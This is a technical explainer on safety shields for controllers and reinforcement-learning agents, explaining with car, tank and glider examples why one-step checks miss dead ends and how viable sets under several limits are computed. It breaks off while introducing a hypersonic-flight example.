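# Safety Shields for Several Limits at Once: Why Safe Steps Can Lead to Unsafe States, and How to Prevent It

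## What a safety shield is and where it sits in a control loop

A safety shield is a module, usually software, that sits between a controller and the physical system that the controller runs. It checks every action the controller proposes. If the action would keep the system within its stated limits, the shield passes it on. Otherwise, the shield changes or replaces it. Control engineers tend to call much the same arrangement a "safety filter", and aerospace engineers tend to call it "run time assurance". The controller may be a person, a conventional program or a neural network.

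Unlike an alarm, a shield has authority over the actuators, the valves, motors and brakes that carry out actions. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in machines that act in the world, notes that an alarm prevents nothing unless some component has the right to intervene. The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) opens with a near-accident over Arizona in May 2016 that shows the difference. A student pilot blacked out in a hard turn, and his F-16 went into a dive. The cockpit warning sounded and his instructor radioed "recover" three times, but he was unconscious and could not respond. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System saved him by rolling the wings level and pulling up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

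### The parts of the loop

The hot water tank in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the parts of a control loop. The tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Once a second, a controller reads the level and decides whether the inlet valve should be open or closed. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, while 0 to 1 litre per second flows out. To reduce wear on the valve, each new setting must last at least three seconds.

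The state is what we need to know about the system now to predict what it can do next. For the tank, this is the water level and the time since the valve last moved. The action is the valve position the controller chooses, open or closed. The model of the dynamics is the rule that determines the next state from the current state and action, and here it consists of the flow figures. The actuator range is the set of actions the hardware can carry out, which here means two valve positions with a required wait between changes. The sampling step is the time between two decisions, here one second.

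Control engineers write this as x⁺ = f(x, u, w), where x is the state, u the action, w a disturbance such as the unknown outflow, and x⁺ the state one step later. Limits take the form g(x, u) ≤ 0. A controller, or policy, is a rule that maps each state to an action.

In an ordinary control loop, the controller sends its action straight to the actuator. A shield sits between the two, receives the state and the desired action, and sends the actual action to the actuator. Hobbs and colleagues give the shield two aims in strict order. The first is to keep the system within its limits, and the second is to stay as close to the desired action as those limits allow.

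The shield that Alshiekh and colleagues computed for the tank forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. This limit follows from the model, in which the valve stays open for three seconds once opened and, in the worst case, 6 litres flow in and nothing flows out. A check of only the next second would allow opening the valve at 95 litres, but the tank could overflow by the end of the third second.

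### Hard limits, soft limits and budgets

Designers use the word "limit" for three rather different things, and a shield handles only one of them directly.

A hard limit marks the point of physical failure or something close to it, so it has to hold at every step. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) lists torque in a robot arm, pressure in a chemical plant and voltage in a power grid as examples where exceeding the limit even once can do lasting damage.

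A soft limit marks a preferred operating range. Briefly leaving that range reduces comfort or efficiency, or increases wear. Controllers usually handle a soft limit by adding a slack variable ε ≥ 0, which loosens the condition to g(x, u) ≤ ε, and penalising ε in the objective. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* that, in convex problems, a large enough penalty ensures that the controller breaks the soft limit only when no solution would have kept it. *DataCenterGym* (2026), a simulator of data-centre scheduling and cooling, includes a controller of this kind, which treats thermal and capacity limits as hard and relaxes others with slack.

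A cumulative budget caps a total over a whole run, such as energy, fuel or wear. Research on safe learning mostly uses this form, and it usually caps the expected total, E[Σ c(x, u)] ≤ d, where c is the cost of a step and d the allowance. Because the cap applies to the average over runs, a single run can still exceed d. For example, a controller that overflows the tank on one day in a hundred satisfies a budget of 0.01 expected overflows per day.

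A step-by-step shield enforces hard limits. Soft limits belong in the objective of the controller behind it, or inside the shield as constraints that it may relax. Adding the remaining allowance to the state turns a budget into a hard limit. Hobbs and colleagues do this for a spacecraft by making fuel a fifth state variable, which thrust reduces and which must never fall below zero. If the original budget was an average over many runs, the new limit is stricter because every run must respect it.

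Designers should separate hard limits from preferred ranges carefully, because treating a preferred range as a hard limit removes actions the shield could otherwise use. A shield that must hold several variables at once may have few actions to spare.

### Masking, projection and switching

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, sort shields by what they do to the action.

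Masking suits a short list of possible actions. The shield tests each action, removes those that fail and lets the controller choose from the rest. With the tank at 95 litres and the valve closed, the shield removes "open" from the list. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a software tool that masks actions by giving the learner a true-or-false entry for each one at every training step. Masking needs a fast way to find a reasonably large set of safe actions. If the shield can verify only one or two in the time available, a learning controller has too few actions left to learn from.

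Projection, which replaces the proposed action with the nearest allowed one, suits actions that vary continuously. Suppose the tank had a better valve, adjustable every second to any inflow from 0 to 2 litres per second. When the tank holds 98.5 litres and there may be no outflow, the shield can allow in at most 1.5 litres over the next second. It reduces a request for 2 litres per second to 1.5 and leaves a request for 1 unchanged. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) proposes this kind of correction for data-centre controllers under temperature and power limits, and the "safety layer" of 2018 is a well-known earlier example. Projection requires a meaningful distance between actions, which a list of unrelated commands may not have. It also requires at least one allowed action, and when there are several limits, there may be no action that satisfies them all.

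Switching replaces the proposed action with one from a simple, well-understood backup controller, such as one that brakes fully. Engineers call this the Simplex architecture. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the basic rule. The shield predicts the state one interval ahead under the desired action, passes the action if that state is in the safe set, and otherwise sends the backup's action. Some versions return control as soon as the system is back in the safe set, while latched versions keep the backup in control until a stated release condition holds. The backup's action may be unrelated to what the original controller was trying to do, but switching takes little computation. Krasowski and colleagues consider a failsafe controller the only feasible replacement when computing the whole set of safe actions would take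 too long.

### Why learning controllers need one

Reinforcement learning trains a controller, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward and gradually shifts towards actions that earned more. It has to try an action to find out what the action does, and on a physical plant that trial may cause an accident. Penalising unsafe behaviour helps only partly, because the agent has to behave unsafely before it can learn from the penalty. The risk remains after training. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that even an agent acting on its best current knowledge is not guaranteed to avoid unsafe choices.

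A shield works from the first training step and doesn't require understanding the neural network. Engineers verify the shield, and their verification still holds if someone retrains the agent or makes it much larger. Hobbs and colleagues caution that this arrangement is meant to raise confidence in safety, and that one should still have some confidence in the controller itself.

The shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. Shielding before the choice, which Alshiekh and colleagues call preemptive, uses masking to give the agent only the safe actions to choose from. The agent still makes the final decision, but its learning algorithm must be able to accept a list of allowed actions. Several common algorithms, including proximal policy optimization and deep Q-learning, have versions that can.

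Shielding after the choice, or post-posed shielding, lets the agent choose any action and corrects unsafe choices by projection or replacement. It works with almost any controller, including one that is already trained, and the agent needs no information about the shield. In one variant, the agent ranks a list of actions and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one. However, the executed action can differ from the one the agent chose, which complicates learning. The shield also has to stay in place after training, because the agent may not have learned to avoid the actions that the shield corrected.

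### Two roots

The word "shield" comes from the branch of computer science that derives programs from logical specifications. In 2015 Roderick Bloem and colleagues proposed computing a shield for reactive systems, which are programs that respond continually to inputs. Alshiekh and colleagues applied the idea to reinforcement learning in 2017. Their specifications use temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, which can express a rule like "once opened, the valve stays open for three seconds" as easily as a maximum level. Computing the shield involves treating control as a game against the environment and requires a finite set of states.

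Control and aerospace engineers developed safety filters over several decades. In their work, states are usually continuous, limits are inequalities, and the mathematics concerns sets of states that a system can be kept inside. The aircraft system that saved the student pilot, in service on the F-16 since 2014, is one of these filters.

The two lines of work now largely overlap. Schoellig and colleagues describe shielding as closely related to the predictive safety filter. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) restates a shielding method from the learning literature and two control-engineering filters under one definition.

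### Guarantees hold for the model

The proofs in papers on shields are about a model of the system, so their guarantees may not hold if the real system behaves differently. Suppose the tank's supply pressure rises and the open valve delivers 3 litres per second, where the model allows at most 2. The shield works as proved and still permits opening the valve at 93 litres, but three seconds later the tank would need to hold 102 litres, which is more than its capacity.

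Krasowski and colleagues require a conformant model, which may be simpler than the real system but must cover all of its safety-relevant behaviour. A model with bounded disturbances can support an absolute guarantee, while a probabilistic model supports a bound on risk. Neither guarantee covers what the model leaves out. Könighofer and colleagues observe that a shield can keep a drone out of every state marked "collision" but cannot ensure that the vision system has recognised the obstacle. Checking safety only at sampled instants also does not strictly rule out a violation between them.

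Enforcing some limits depends less on the model than enforcing others. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes live trials of a learned controller on the cooling systems of two commercial buildings. The controller could guarantee by construction that its own actions stayed within limits, but it could only predict whether future sensor readings would. It therefore kept a safety margin for those readings and fell back on the existing controller when no safe action remained.

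### Terms

The two traditions use different words for many of the same things. The dead end is probably the oddest of these to a newcomer. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything, but no braking will stop it in time.

| Term | Meaning | Also called |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal controller | The controller or learned policy that pursues the task and whose actions the shield checks | Primary controller |
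| One-step check | A test that asks only whether the next state will respect the limits | |
| Dead end | A state that breaks no limit yet but from which every possible sequence of actions breaks one later | Inevitable collision state |
| Viable set | All states from which some sequence of possible actions keeps every limit for all future time | Viability kernel, winning region |
| Control-invariant set | A set of states inside which some choice of possible actions can always keep the system | Controlled invariant set |
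| Barrier function | A function of the state, nonnegative on the set to be kept, that bounds how fast the system may approach the set's edge | |
| Compatibility | The property that one and the same action, within the actuators' range, can meet the conditions for all limits | |
| Backup controller | A fixed, simple controller to which the shield can hand over and whose safety engineers establish beforehand | Failsafe controller, fallback policy |
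| Recovery policy | A controller, often learned, that brings the system back from risky states | |
| Recursive feasibility | The property that if the shield's problem has a solution now, it will have one at the next step too | |
| Terminal set | A control-invariant set in which a predicted trajectory must end, so that safety continues past the prediction | Backup set |
| Intervention | A step at which the shield executes something other than the proposed action | |

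## Why an action that is safe now can leave no safe action later

The car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour is clearly in a dead end. Most dead ends are harder to recognise because every reading still looks normal. A slower car with a shield that checks one step ahead shows how a system gets into one.

### A car that accelerates towards a wall

The car drives in a straight line towards a wall 10 metres away. Its state consists of its position p, in metres from the start, and its speed v. The only limit is p ≤ 10. Every half second the controller chooses an acceleration a between −2 and +2 m/s², which the car holds until the next choice, so that

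p⁺ = p + 0.5v + 0.125a and v⁺ = v + 0.5a.

The car starts at rest and the controller always outputs an acceleration of +2 m/s². After k steps the car has travelled k²/4 metres and is moving at k metres per second. Stopping from speed v under full braking takes v²/(2 × 2) = v²/4 metres. The shield's one-step check approves an acceleration if the next position is at most 10 metres.

| Step | Position (m) | Speed (m/s) | Where full braking would stop the car (m) | Does the check approve +2? |
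|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| 3 | 2.25 | 3 | 4.5 | Yes |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 | Yes |
| 5 | 6.25 | 5 | 12.5 | Yes |
| 6 | 9 | 6 | 18 | No, and no other action passes |

At step 6, accelerating would take the car to 12.25 metres and full braking would take it to 11.75. Both are past the wall, so the shield can approve neither. The crash was already unavoidable at step 5. The car was then at 6.25 metres, well short of the wall, but even with full braking it would have needed until 12.5 metres to stop. Step 4 was the last point from which it could stop in time, because full braking would have stopped it at 8 metres. The acceleration that the shield approved at step 4 therefore made the crash unavoidable, two steps before the shield first ran out of actions. Braking fully from step 6 instead of step 5 also raises the impact speed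 from 3.2 m/s to 5.7 m/s.

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) calls a state like the one at step 6 "stuck", meaning that it is not unsafe but the shield allows no action from it. The paper's safety proof has to assume that a shielded controller never reaches a stuck state, because there is no bound on the risk from there. After a failure, a log of the moments when the shield found no action would lead investigators to step 6, although the mistake was at step 4.

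Running the same check against a nearer wall adds a fixed margin, but no fixed margin suits both fast and slow cars. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so a car that is twice as fast needs four times the room. Suppose the shield uses a wall at 8 metres. It still approves the acceleration at step 4, because the next position is only 6.25 metres, and one step later every available action ends beyond 8 metres. Blocking that acceleration takes a margin of more than 3.75 metres. A car moving at 1 m/s would then have to keep the same distance, although it can stop in 25 centimetres.

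Checking a few more steps has a similar weakness. A check that requires three steps within the limit rejects +2 at step 4, but it accepts +1, after which the car cannot stop before 11.2 metres. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes the same fault in robot planners, whose plans can satisfy every constraint and still end at high speed just short of an obstacle. Fraichard (2007), in *A Short Paper about Motion Safety*, notes that a finite horizon is adequate among fixed obstacles if it covers the robot's stopping time. Among moving obstacles, the collision may lie beyond any horizon the designer picks.

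### Dead ends and the viable set

Let K be the set of states that keep every limit, and U the set of actions within the actuator range. If there are no disturbances, the viable set is

V = {x₀ ∈ K : some sequence of actions u₀, u₁, u₂, … in U keeps xₖ in K for every k ≥ 0}.

A dead end is a state in K but not in V. For the car, V consists of the states at positions up to 10 metres in which the car is standing still, is moving away from the wall, or satisfies v² ≤ 4(10 − p). The highest viable speed is 4.9 m/s at 4 metres, 3.9 m/s at 6.25 metres and 2 m/s at 9 metres. Hobbs and colleagues derive the same curve for a car whose acceleration is at most 1.

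Roboticists usually describe the problem in terms of the states to avoid, those from which a collision is inevitable. In *The region of inevitable collision*, LaValle (2020) points out that the region these states form can look quite different from the obstacles. A small aircraft that flies into a cave of narrow, winding corridors may have no way to avoid a crash. The region then includes the whole interior of the cave and every state outside it from which the aircraft can no longer avoid entering.

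A shield has to keep the system in V, and that is enough to keep it within the limits. From a viable state, some sequence of actions keeps the system within the limits forever. The first action leads to a state from which the rest of the sequence still works, so that state is viable too. Every viable state therefore has at least one action that leads to another viable state.

No action leads from a dead end to a viable state. If one did, the system could take it and then follow the sequence that works from the viable state, keeping every limit forever, which contradicts the definition of a dead end. A system that leaves V therefore cannot return without breaking a limit first. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) add in *Safe Value Functions* that such a system will break a limit within finite time.

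A shield should therefore approve an action only if the next state lies in V. *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (2021) states that this condition is necessary and sufficient for a safe policy. In *Viability of Future Actions* (2025), Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues define the critical set as the pairs of a viable state and an action that leaves V. At step 4, every positive acceleration is in the car's critical set. Coasting for half a second brings the car to 6 metres at 4 m/s, and full braking then stops it exactly at the wall. The correct upper limit on acceleration at step 4 is therefore zero, but the one-step check allows +2.

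Much of the confusion in this area comes from the word "safe", which some authors apply to every state in K and others only to the states in V. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) follow the first usage in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, so they can write that some safe states inevitably lead to failure. Hobbs and colleagues do not count such states as safe.

Disturbances make the definition stricter. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, Xiong, Du and Huang (2023) study tasks of fixed length in which an action can have several possible outcomes. Working backwards from the last step, they call a state potentially unsafe if every action has some chance of leading to a state that is unsafe or potentially unsafe. A controller that never enters an unsafe state exists exactly when the starting state is not potentially unsafe,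 so no shield can guarantee safety from a potentially unsafe start. If the noise is unbounded, nothing can guarantee safety forever, so Eisele and colleagues require only that some policy avoid failure for T steps with probability at least 1 − δ.

### A glider with two limits

The car had one limit, but two limits together can create dead ends that neither would create alone. In a constructed example, an aircraft glides with its engine at idle, 50 metres above an altitude floor. It flies at 60 m/s and must stay at or above its stall speed of 55 m/s, below which the wings no longer provide enough lift. The autopilot controls only the pitch of the nose. Raising the nose turns speed into height and lowering it turns height into speed, but neither replaces the energy lost to drag.

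Pilots and engineers put both limits on one scale using energy height, h + v²/2g, where h is height, v is speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Slowing from 60 to 55 m/s reduces energy height by (60² − 55²)/(2 × 9.81), or about 29 metres. Adding the 50 metres above the floor gives a reserve of about 79 metres. If drag reduces energy height by 3 metres every second, the reserve lasts about 26 seconds.

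After that the aircraft is at the altitude floor and at stall speed. Lowering the nose breaks the altitude limit and keeping it up breaks the speed limit, so the autopilot can keep either limit, but no pitch command keeps both. A one-step check would have found an acceptable pitch command at every moment until then.

With pitch control alone, the aircraft was bound to become unsafe from the start, because the autopilot could not make the energy reserve last longer than 26 seconds. Engine thrust can prevent this, but if it takes 8 seconds to build, someone has to open the throttle by about the 18-second mark. At that point the aircraft might be 24 metres above the floor at 55 m/s, or at the floor at 59 m/s, depending on how the autopilot has divided the energy between height and speed.

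Eight seconds is a realistic figure. The US rule for large aircraft in eCFR's *Landing climb* requires a climb gradient of at least 3.2 percent with the thrust available 8 seconds after the pilot starts moving the thrust controls up from flight idle.

Suppose the throttle opens at 20 seconds instead. When thrust arrives at 28 seconds, the aircraft has too little energy to keep both limits, and the shortfall is equivalent to about 5 metres of height. It can hold 55 m/s and sink 5 metres below the floor, or hold its height and slow to about 54 m/s. So at 20 seconds the autopilot can still keep either limit indefinitely, but not both. These figures assume that drag stays constant and that the wings still hold the aircraft up slightly below 55 m/s, so a real aircraft would probably do worse.

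The crash of Asiana Airlines flight 214 at San Francisco in 2013 followed a similar course. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates air accidents, the aircraft was slightly above the desired glidepath at 500 feet and had just reached the proper approach speed of 137 knots. But the thrust levers were at idle, and it was descending at about 1,200 feet per minute, when about 700 would have kept it on the glidepath. The right response then was a go-around, in which the pilot adds thrust and climbs away. The crew added thrust for a go-around at around 90 feet and 110 knots. By then, the NTSB found, the aircraft no longer had the performance to complete it. Since 500 feet, it had lost 125 metres of height, and speed equivalent in energy to another 90 metres.

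### Why separate guarantees do not add up

Write K₁ and K₂ for the states that keep each of two limits, and V(K₁) and V(K₂) for the states that are viable for each limit on its own. Then

V(K₁ ∩ K₂) ⊆ V(K₁) ∩ V(K₂),

and the set on the left is often smaller. Membership of the set on the right requires a sequence of actions that keeps the first limit and a sequence that keeps the second. Membership of the set on the left requires a single sequence that does both. At 20 seconds the aircraft has two escape routes, and each one breaks the other limit.

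Parthasarathi and Fraichard (2007), in *An Inevitable Collision State-Checker for a Car-Like Vehicle*, give the matching formula for a robot among several obstacles. The doomed states are ⋂ᵩ ⋃ᵢ C(i, φ), where C(i, φ) is the set of starting states from which trajectory φ hits obstacle i. Because the union is inside the intersection, a state is doomed if every trajectory hits something, even if no single obstacle blocks them all. Computing the doomed states for each obstacle separately and then combining them would miss those cases. Althoff, Brand and colleagues (2011), in *Computing unions of inevitable collision states and increasing safety to unexpected obstacles*, note that a new obstacle therefore normally means starting the computation again, and they propose a modified calculation to avoid this.

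*Compositions of Multiple Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints* (Breeden and Panagou, 2022) gives an example with inertia but no engine lag. A vehicle on a plane heads straight into the corner where two walls meet. It can accelerate by up to 1 m/s² forwards or backwards and, independently, by up to 1 m/s² to either side. Suppose the walls lie at 45 degrees to its path, and it is moving at 1 m/s with the corner 25 centimetres ahead. It can just avoid either wall by braking fully and swerving away from that wall. But to avoid both, it has to stop before the corner, which takes 50 centimetres.

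### Where dead ends come from

Inertia traps the car. The controller can change the acceleration at once, but speed takes time to change and position takes longer still. Inertia matters even more when the obstacle moves. Fraichard shows that a robot facing an object that approaches at speed w needs (v + w)²/2a metres, where a is now the robot's maximum acceleration, because it must stop and then reverse until it matches the object's speed. If the wall in the example were 6 metres away at step 4 and moving towards the car at 1 m/s, the car would need 6.25 metres and would already be in a dead end.

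Weak actuators enlarge the region of dead ends. If the car's brakes could decelerate it at only 1 m/s², braking from step 4 would end at 12 metres, and step 3 would be the last state from which it could stop. Slow actuators also enlarge the region, even when they are powerful. The aircraft's engine has enough thrust but delivers it 8 seconds after the command, and the water tank's valve has a three-second wait.

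Delay can arise anywhere between the sensor and the actuator, including in the shield's own computation. According to *Physical AI*, a safe handover to a backup controller requires, among other conditions, enough lead time to cover sensing and switching delays. If every command to the car takes effect half a second late, a decision to brake at step 4 comes too late, because the previous command carries the car to 6.25 metres at 5 m/s before the brakes respond. The decision has to come at step 3.

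More powerful actuators do not help when two limits require opposite changes to the same input. An aircraft that could pitch twice as fast still could not use pitch to protect both its height and its speed. A designer can look for this conflict before computing anything by listing, for each limit, which way each input must change when the system gets close to that limit.

As a stored resource runs down, a system can move from a viable state to one from which it can no longer stay safe, even if the controller does nothing unusual. An aircraft's energy height and a spacecraft's fuel are both such resources. Running out is harmless if the system can stay somewhere safe without using the resource. Hobbs and colleagues show that their spacecraft can settle into an orbit around its target that needs no thrust and never comes too close. The gliding aircraft cannot stay above its floor without using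 up energy height.

### When a one-step check is enough

The simple check is correct for systems in which every state within the limits has at least one available action that keeps the system within them, whatever disturbance the model allows. The same then holds at every later state, so K contains no dead ends and V equals K. Such a K is called control-invariant. *Computing Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions* (2025), which treats the safe region as the intersection of several constraints, notes that without this property a controller cannot always keep the system inside that region.

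In continuous time, a designer needs to check only the edge of K. At each point there, some available action must stop the system from moving outwards. This test rests on Nagumo's theorem, which Hobbs and colleagues give. Under suitable regularity conditions, a system stays in a set if and only if it never moves outwards at the edge. The car fails the test because, when it is at the wall with any forward speed, no acceleration can stop it from moving forwards at that instant. If the controller could set the speed directly, it could choose zero, and the car would pass.

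More generally, the risk of a dead end depends on how directly an action affects the limited variable. *Physical AI* notes that a speed command acts on position through one integration and a torque command through two. LaValle writes that systems without drift, which stay where they are when no action is applied, have no dead ends other than the obstacles themselves. A very slow robot behaves almost like such a system.

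Whether the water tank passes the test depends on its valve. If the valve can take any setting every second, the controller can close it when the water is near the top and open it when the water is near the bottom, so a one-step check is enough. With the three-second valve, the tank fails the test because it can overflow from 95 litres.

With several limits, the edge includes the corners where two or more limits bind at once, and the gliding aircraft shows why designers must test these too. The aircraft can raise its nose at the altitude floor if it has speed to spare, and it can lower its nose at stall speed if it has height to spare. It has no acceptable command only at the corner where it reaches both limits, but with the engine at idle, that corner makes every state a dead end. Testing one limit at a time is enough if the limits' edges never meet, or if each limit depends on its own part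 of the state and its own actuator. Breeden and Panagou report that most work with several limits assumes one of these two conditions.

Years of operation without an accident cannot replace the test. Fraichard looked at five robots that had moved among crowds for long periods without noticeable collision problems: four museum and exhibition guides and an automated wheelchair. All five used methods that ignored either the future motion of the people around them or any collision beyond a fixed time. Fraichard conjectures that the people were avoiding the robots.

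## Computing the states from which every limit can still be kept

The viable set has to be computed before a shield can keep a system in it. For a system with finitely many states and actions, a short procedure finds the set exactly. The procedure runs once, before the system starts, and the shield then looks up the allowed actions in a table.

### Pruning the dead ends

1. List every state that keeps all the limits.
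2. Delete each state from which no action leads to a state still on the list.
3. Repeat step 2 until a full pass deletes nothing.
4. In each remaining state, allow only the actions that lead to another remaining state.

Suppose the car can choose only −2, 0 or +2 m/s² and cannot reverse. Its speed is then always a whole number of metres per second, and its position a multiple of 25 centimetres. Speeds of 7 m/s and above need at least 12.25 metres to stop, which is more than the whole distance to the wall, so we can leave them off the list. That leaves 41 positions and 7 speeds, or 287 states.

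Each state is a pair (position, speed). Round one deletes the states from which even full braking takes the car past 10 metres in a single step. These include (8.5, 4), (8.75, 5) and (9, 6), from which braking takes the car to 10.25, 11 and 11.75 metres. Round two deletes (6.25, 5), because its three actions lead to those three states. An acceleration of +2 is then no longer allowed at (4, 4), because it leads to (6.25, 5). Braking and coasting are still allowed there, because they lead to (5.75, 3) and (6, 4), which are not deleted.

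The first six rounds delete 36, 25, 16, 9, 4 and 1 states, and the seventh deletes none. The remaining 196 are exactly the grid states from which full braking stops the car in time. If the nominal controller keeps outputting +2 and the shield substitutes the nearest allowed action, the car coasts for one step from 4 metres, brakes for the next four steps, and stops at the wall.

The procedure never removes a viable state, because it removes a state only when every action breaks a limit or leads to a state already removed. Each remaining state has an action that breaks no limit and leads to a remaining state, so the system can keep every limit forever. The remaining states are therefore exactly the viable ones, and a shield that uses them blocks no action it could safely have allowed.

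The procedure must run to the end, because after k rounds the list contains the states from which the car can keep the limit for k more steps, and some of these states may be dead ends. The state (1.25, 6), for example, stays on the list for five rounds and is removed in the sixth. A program that caps the number of rounds to save time can return such a state as safe.

### All limits have to go in together

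Suppose the car must also keep its speed at or above 1 m/s. No state is then viable, because a car that must keep moving towards a wall will hit it. Pruning with both limits together deletes every state, the last of them in round 21. If each limit is considered separately, the car can keep the minimum speed forever from any state that meets it, by holding its speed, and it can stop before the wall from 155 of those states. A designer who computed the two sets separately and kept the overlap would therefore wrongly accept those 155 states as safe.

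The conflict becomes visible only at the end, at (9.75, 1). There, the table for the wall allows only braking, while the table for minimum speed allows only coasting or accelerating, so the two tables have no action in common.

The sets computed for each limit separately are still a useful starting point, because their overlap contains the whole joint viable set. Pruning that overlap again with all the limits applied together gives the same answer as starting from the full list of states, often with less work.

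The water tank has a milder version of the same problem, because its 93-litre cutoff can be worked out only from the capacity and the valve's three-second rule together.

Test runs can easily miss such conflicts. In *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024) gave a navigating robot two sets of rules. One prevented collisions, and the other stopped the robot from repeating a move in the same place while that move was still in its memory. With a memory of 100 moves, the shield ran out of acceptable actions in 336 of 500 test episodes when actions were sorted into 3 classes, and in none when they were sorted into 30. But an offline logical check found that the 30-class version could run out too. The check only determines whether every state has an acceptable action, so if it fails, the designer has to change the rules or the system.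 Pruning instead finds the states where the existing rules can work.

### A game against the environment

So far each action has had one known result. With an uncertain outflow or a gusting wind, an action can have several possible results, and a guarantee has to cover them all. Computer scientists describe this as a safety game. The environment chooses any behaviour the model permits, the system chooses an action, and the system loses if it ever reaches an unsafe state. The winning region is the set of states from which the system can avoid losing whatever the environment does.

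The same pruning computes the winning region if step 2 keeps a state on the list only when it has an action that leads to a remaining state whatever the environment does. Alshiekh and colleagues built the tank's game by combining a small automaton for the rules with another for the water's behaviour. The game had 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second. The solution contains a lower cutoff as well as the upper one. The level must be at least 4 litres when the valve closes, because up to 3 litres can drain before the valve may open again.

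Their construction counts any behaviour outside the model as a win for the system, so the shield does not block actions because of events the designer has ruled out.

### Continuous states

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability applies the same idea to continuous states by giving each state a number instead of a yes or no. Let ℓ(x) be the margin to the limit in state x, negative if the system has broken it. For the car, ℓ = 10 − p. With several limits, ℓ is the smallest of the individual margins, which is how the method treats them jointly. The value of a state is the smallest margin the system will ever have, if the controller acts as well as possible and the disturbance as badly as possible:

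W(x) = max over control strategies, min over disturbances, of the lowest ℓ(x(t)) for t ≥ 0.

The viable set consists of the states where W(x) ≥ 0. For the car moving forwards, W = 10 − p − v²/4. At (4, 4), W = 2, so the car stops with 2 metres to spare under full braking. At (6.25, 5), W = −2.5, so the car overshoots by 2.5 metres even under full braking.

Most systems have no such formula, so engineers compute W numerically. They start with a time horizon of zero, where W = ℓ, and lengthen the horizon T according to

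∂W/∂T = min{0, max over u, min over w, of ∇W · f(x, u, w)},

where f now gives the rate of change of the state. The expression after the comma is the rate at which W changes along the system's path when both sides play their best moves. Because of the zero, W can only fall as the horizon grows, just as pruning can only delete. When W stops falling everywhere, it is the answer for an unlimited horizon. For the car's formula, full braking gives −v + v = 0, so W has indeed settled.

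A shield can leave the nominal controller's actions unchanged while W is well above zero. When W is near zero, the shield applies the action that maximises ∇W · f, which for the car is full braking. The numerical solution is usually stored on a grid of points, so the method has the same problems with accuracy and size as pruning.

### Margins for weak brakes, delay and coarse cells

The state (4, 4) is safe only if the brakes deliver 2 m/s² immediately. Suppose the manufacturer guarantees only 1.8 m/s², and the car continues at constant speed for half a second before the brakes respond.

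| Guaranteed braking | Delay | Where the car stops from (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s² | None | 8.00 m |
| 1.8 m/s² | None | 8.44 m |
| 2 m/s² | 0.5 s | 10.00 m |
| 1.8 m/s² | 0.5 s | 10.44 m |

The car stays safe with either fault alone but not with both. With both, the condition for safety becomes p + 0.5v + v²/3.6 ≤ 10, and the highest safe speed at 4 metres falls from 4.9 to 3.8 m/s.

The pruning treats weak brakes as a disturbance and keeps a state only if some action works for every braking strength the model allows. To account for delay, the state must also include the command already on its way to the actuator, which gives the car 861 states instead of 287. With full-strength brakes, (4, 4) is viable if the command on its way is 0 and a dead end if it is +2.

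Grid cells introduce an error of their own. Braking at 1.8 m/s² for half a second slows the car from 4 to 3.1 m/s, which is not a whole number, so the designer has to group nearby states into cells. The states in one cell may lead to different outcomes. Take a cell that covers positions from 5.5 to 6.5 metres and speeds from 3.5 to 4.5 m/s. With full-strength brakes and no delay, a car at its centre, (6, 4), stops exactly at the wall. A car at its worst corner, (6.5, 4.5), could not stop before 11.6 metres, which is past the wall. If the program tests only the centre, it keeps the cell even though a car at that corner would crash.

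Small time steps can make this worse. Suppose a cell covers positions from 9 to 10 metres and speeds from 0.5 to 1.5 m/s, and the shield acts every tenth of a second. Coasting from the centre moves the car from 9.5 to 9.6 metres, still in the same cell. A program that tests only the centre finds that the car can coast there forever, so the shield allows coasting until the car hits the wall.

The sound method follows every state in the cell and keeps the cell only if a single action takes all of them into remaining cells. This excludes some safe states. For example, a car at (5.5, 3.5) could stop at 8.6 metres, but its state is excluded because it shares a cell with the car that cannot stop in time. Smaller cells exclude fewer safe states but take more computation. Leaving actions out of the list can only shrink the computed set, so a coarse list of actions is safe to use.

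### A shield for hypersonic flight

*Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (Rastgoftar, 2026) applies pruning to a system whose limits can conflict. The simulated vehicle flies in a vertical plane and has an air-breathing engine that gives thrust only between Mach 4 and Mach 15. Its state consists of altitude, speed, mass and flight-path angle (the angle at which it climbs or descends). The controller chooses the throttle and the angle of attack (the angle at which the vehicle meets the air). The vehicle is meant to cruise at an altitude of 35 kilometres and a speed of 2,500 m/s.

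Six of the 11 limits are soft and set upper and lower bounds on altitude, speed and flight-path angle. The five hard limits cap dynamic pressure (the pressure of the oncoming air), structural load, heating rate and Mach number, and require a Mach number of at least 4. Diving is one way to regain speed near Mach 4, but it takes the vehicle into denser air, where pressure and heating rise.

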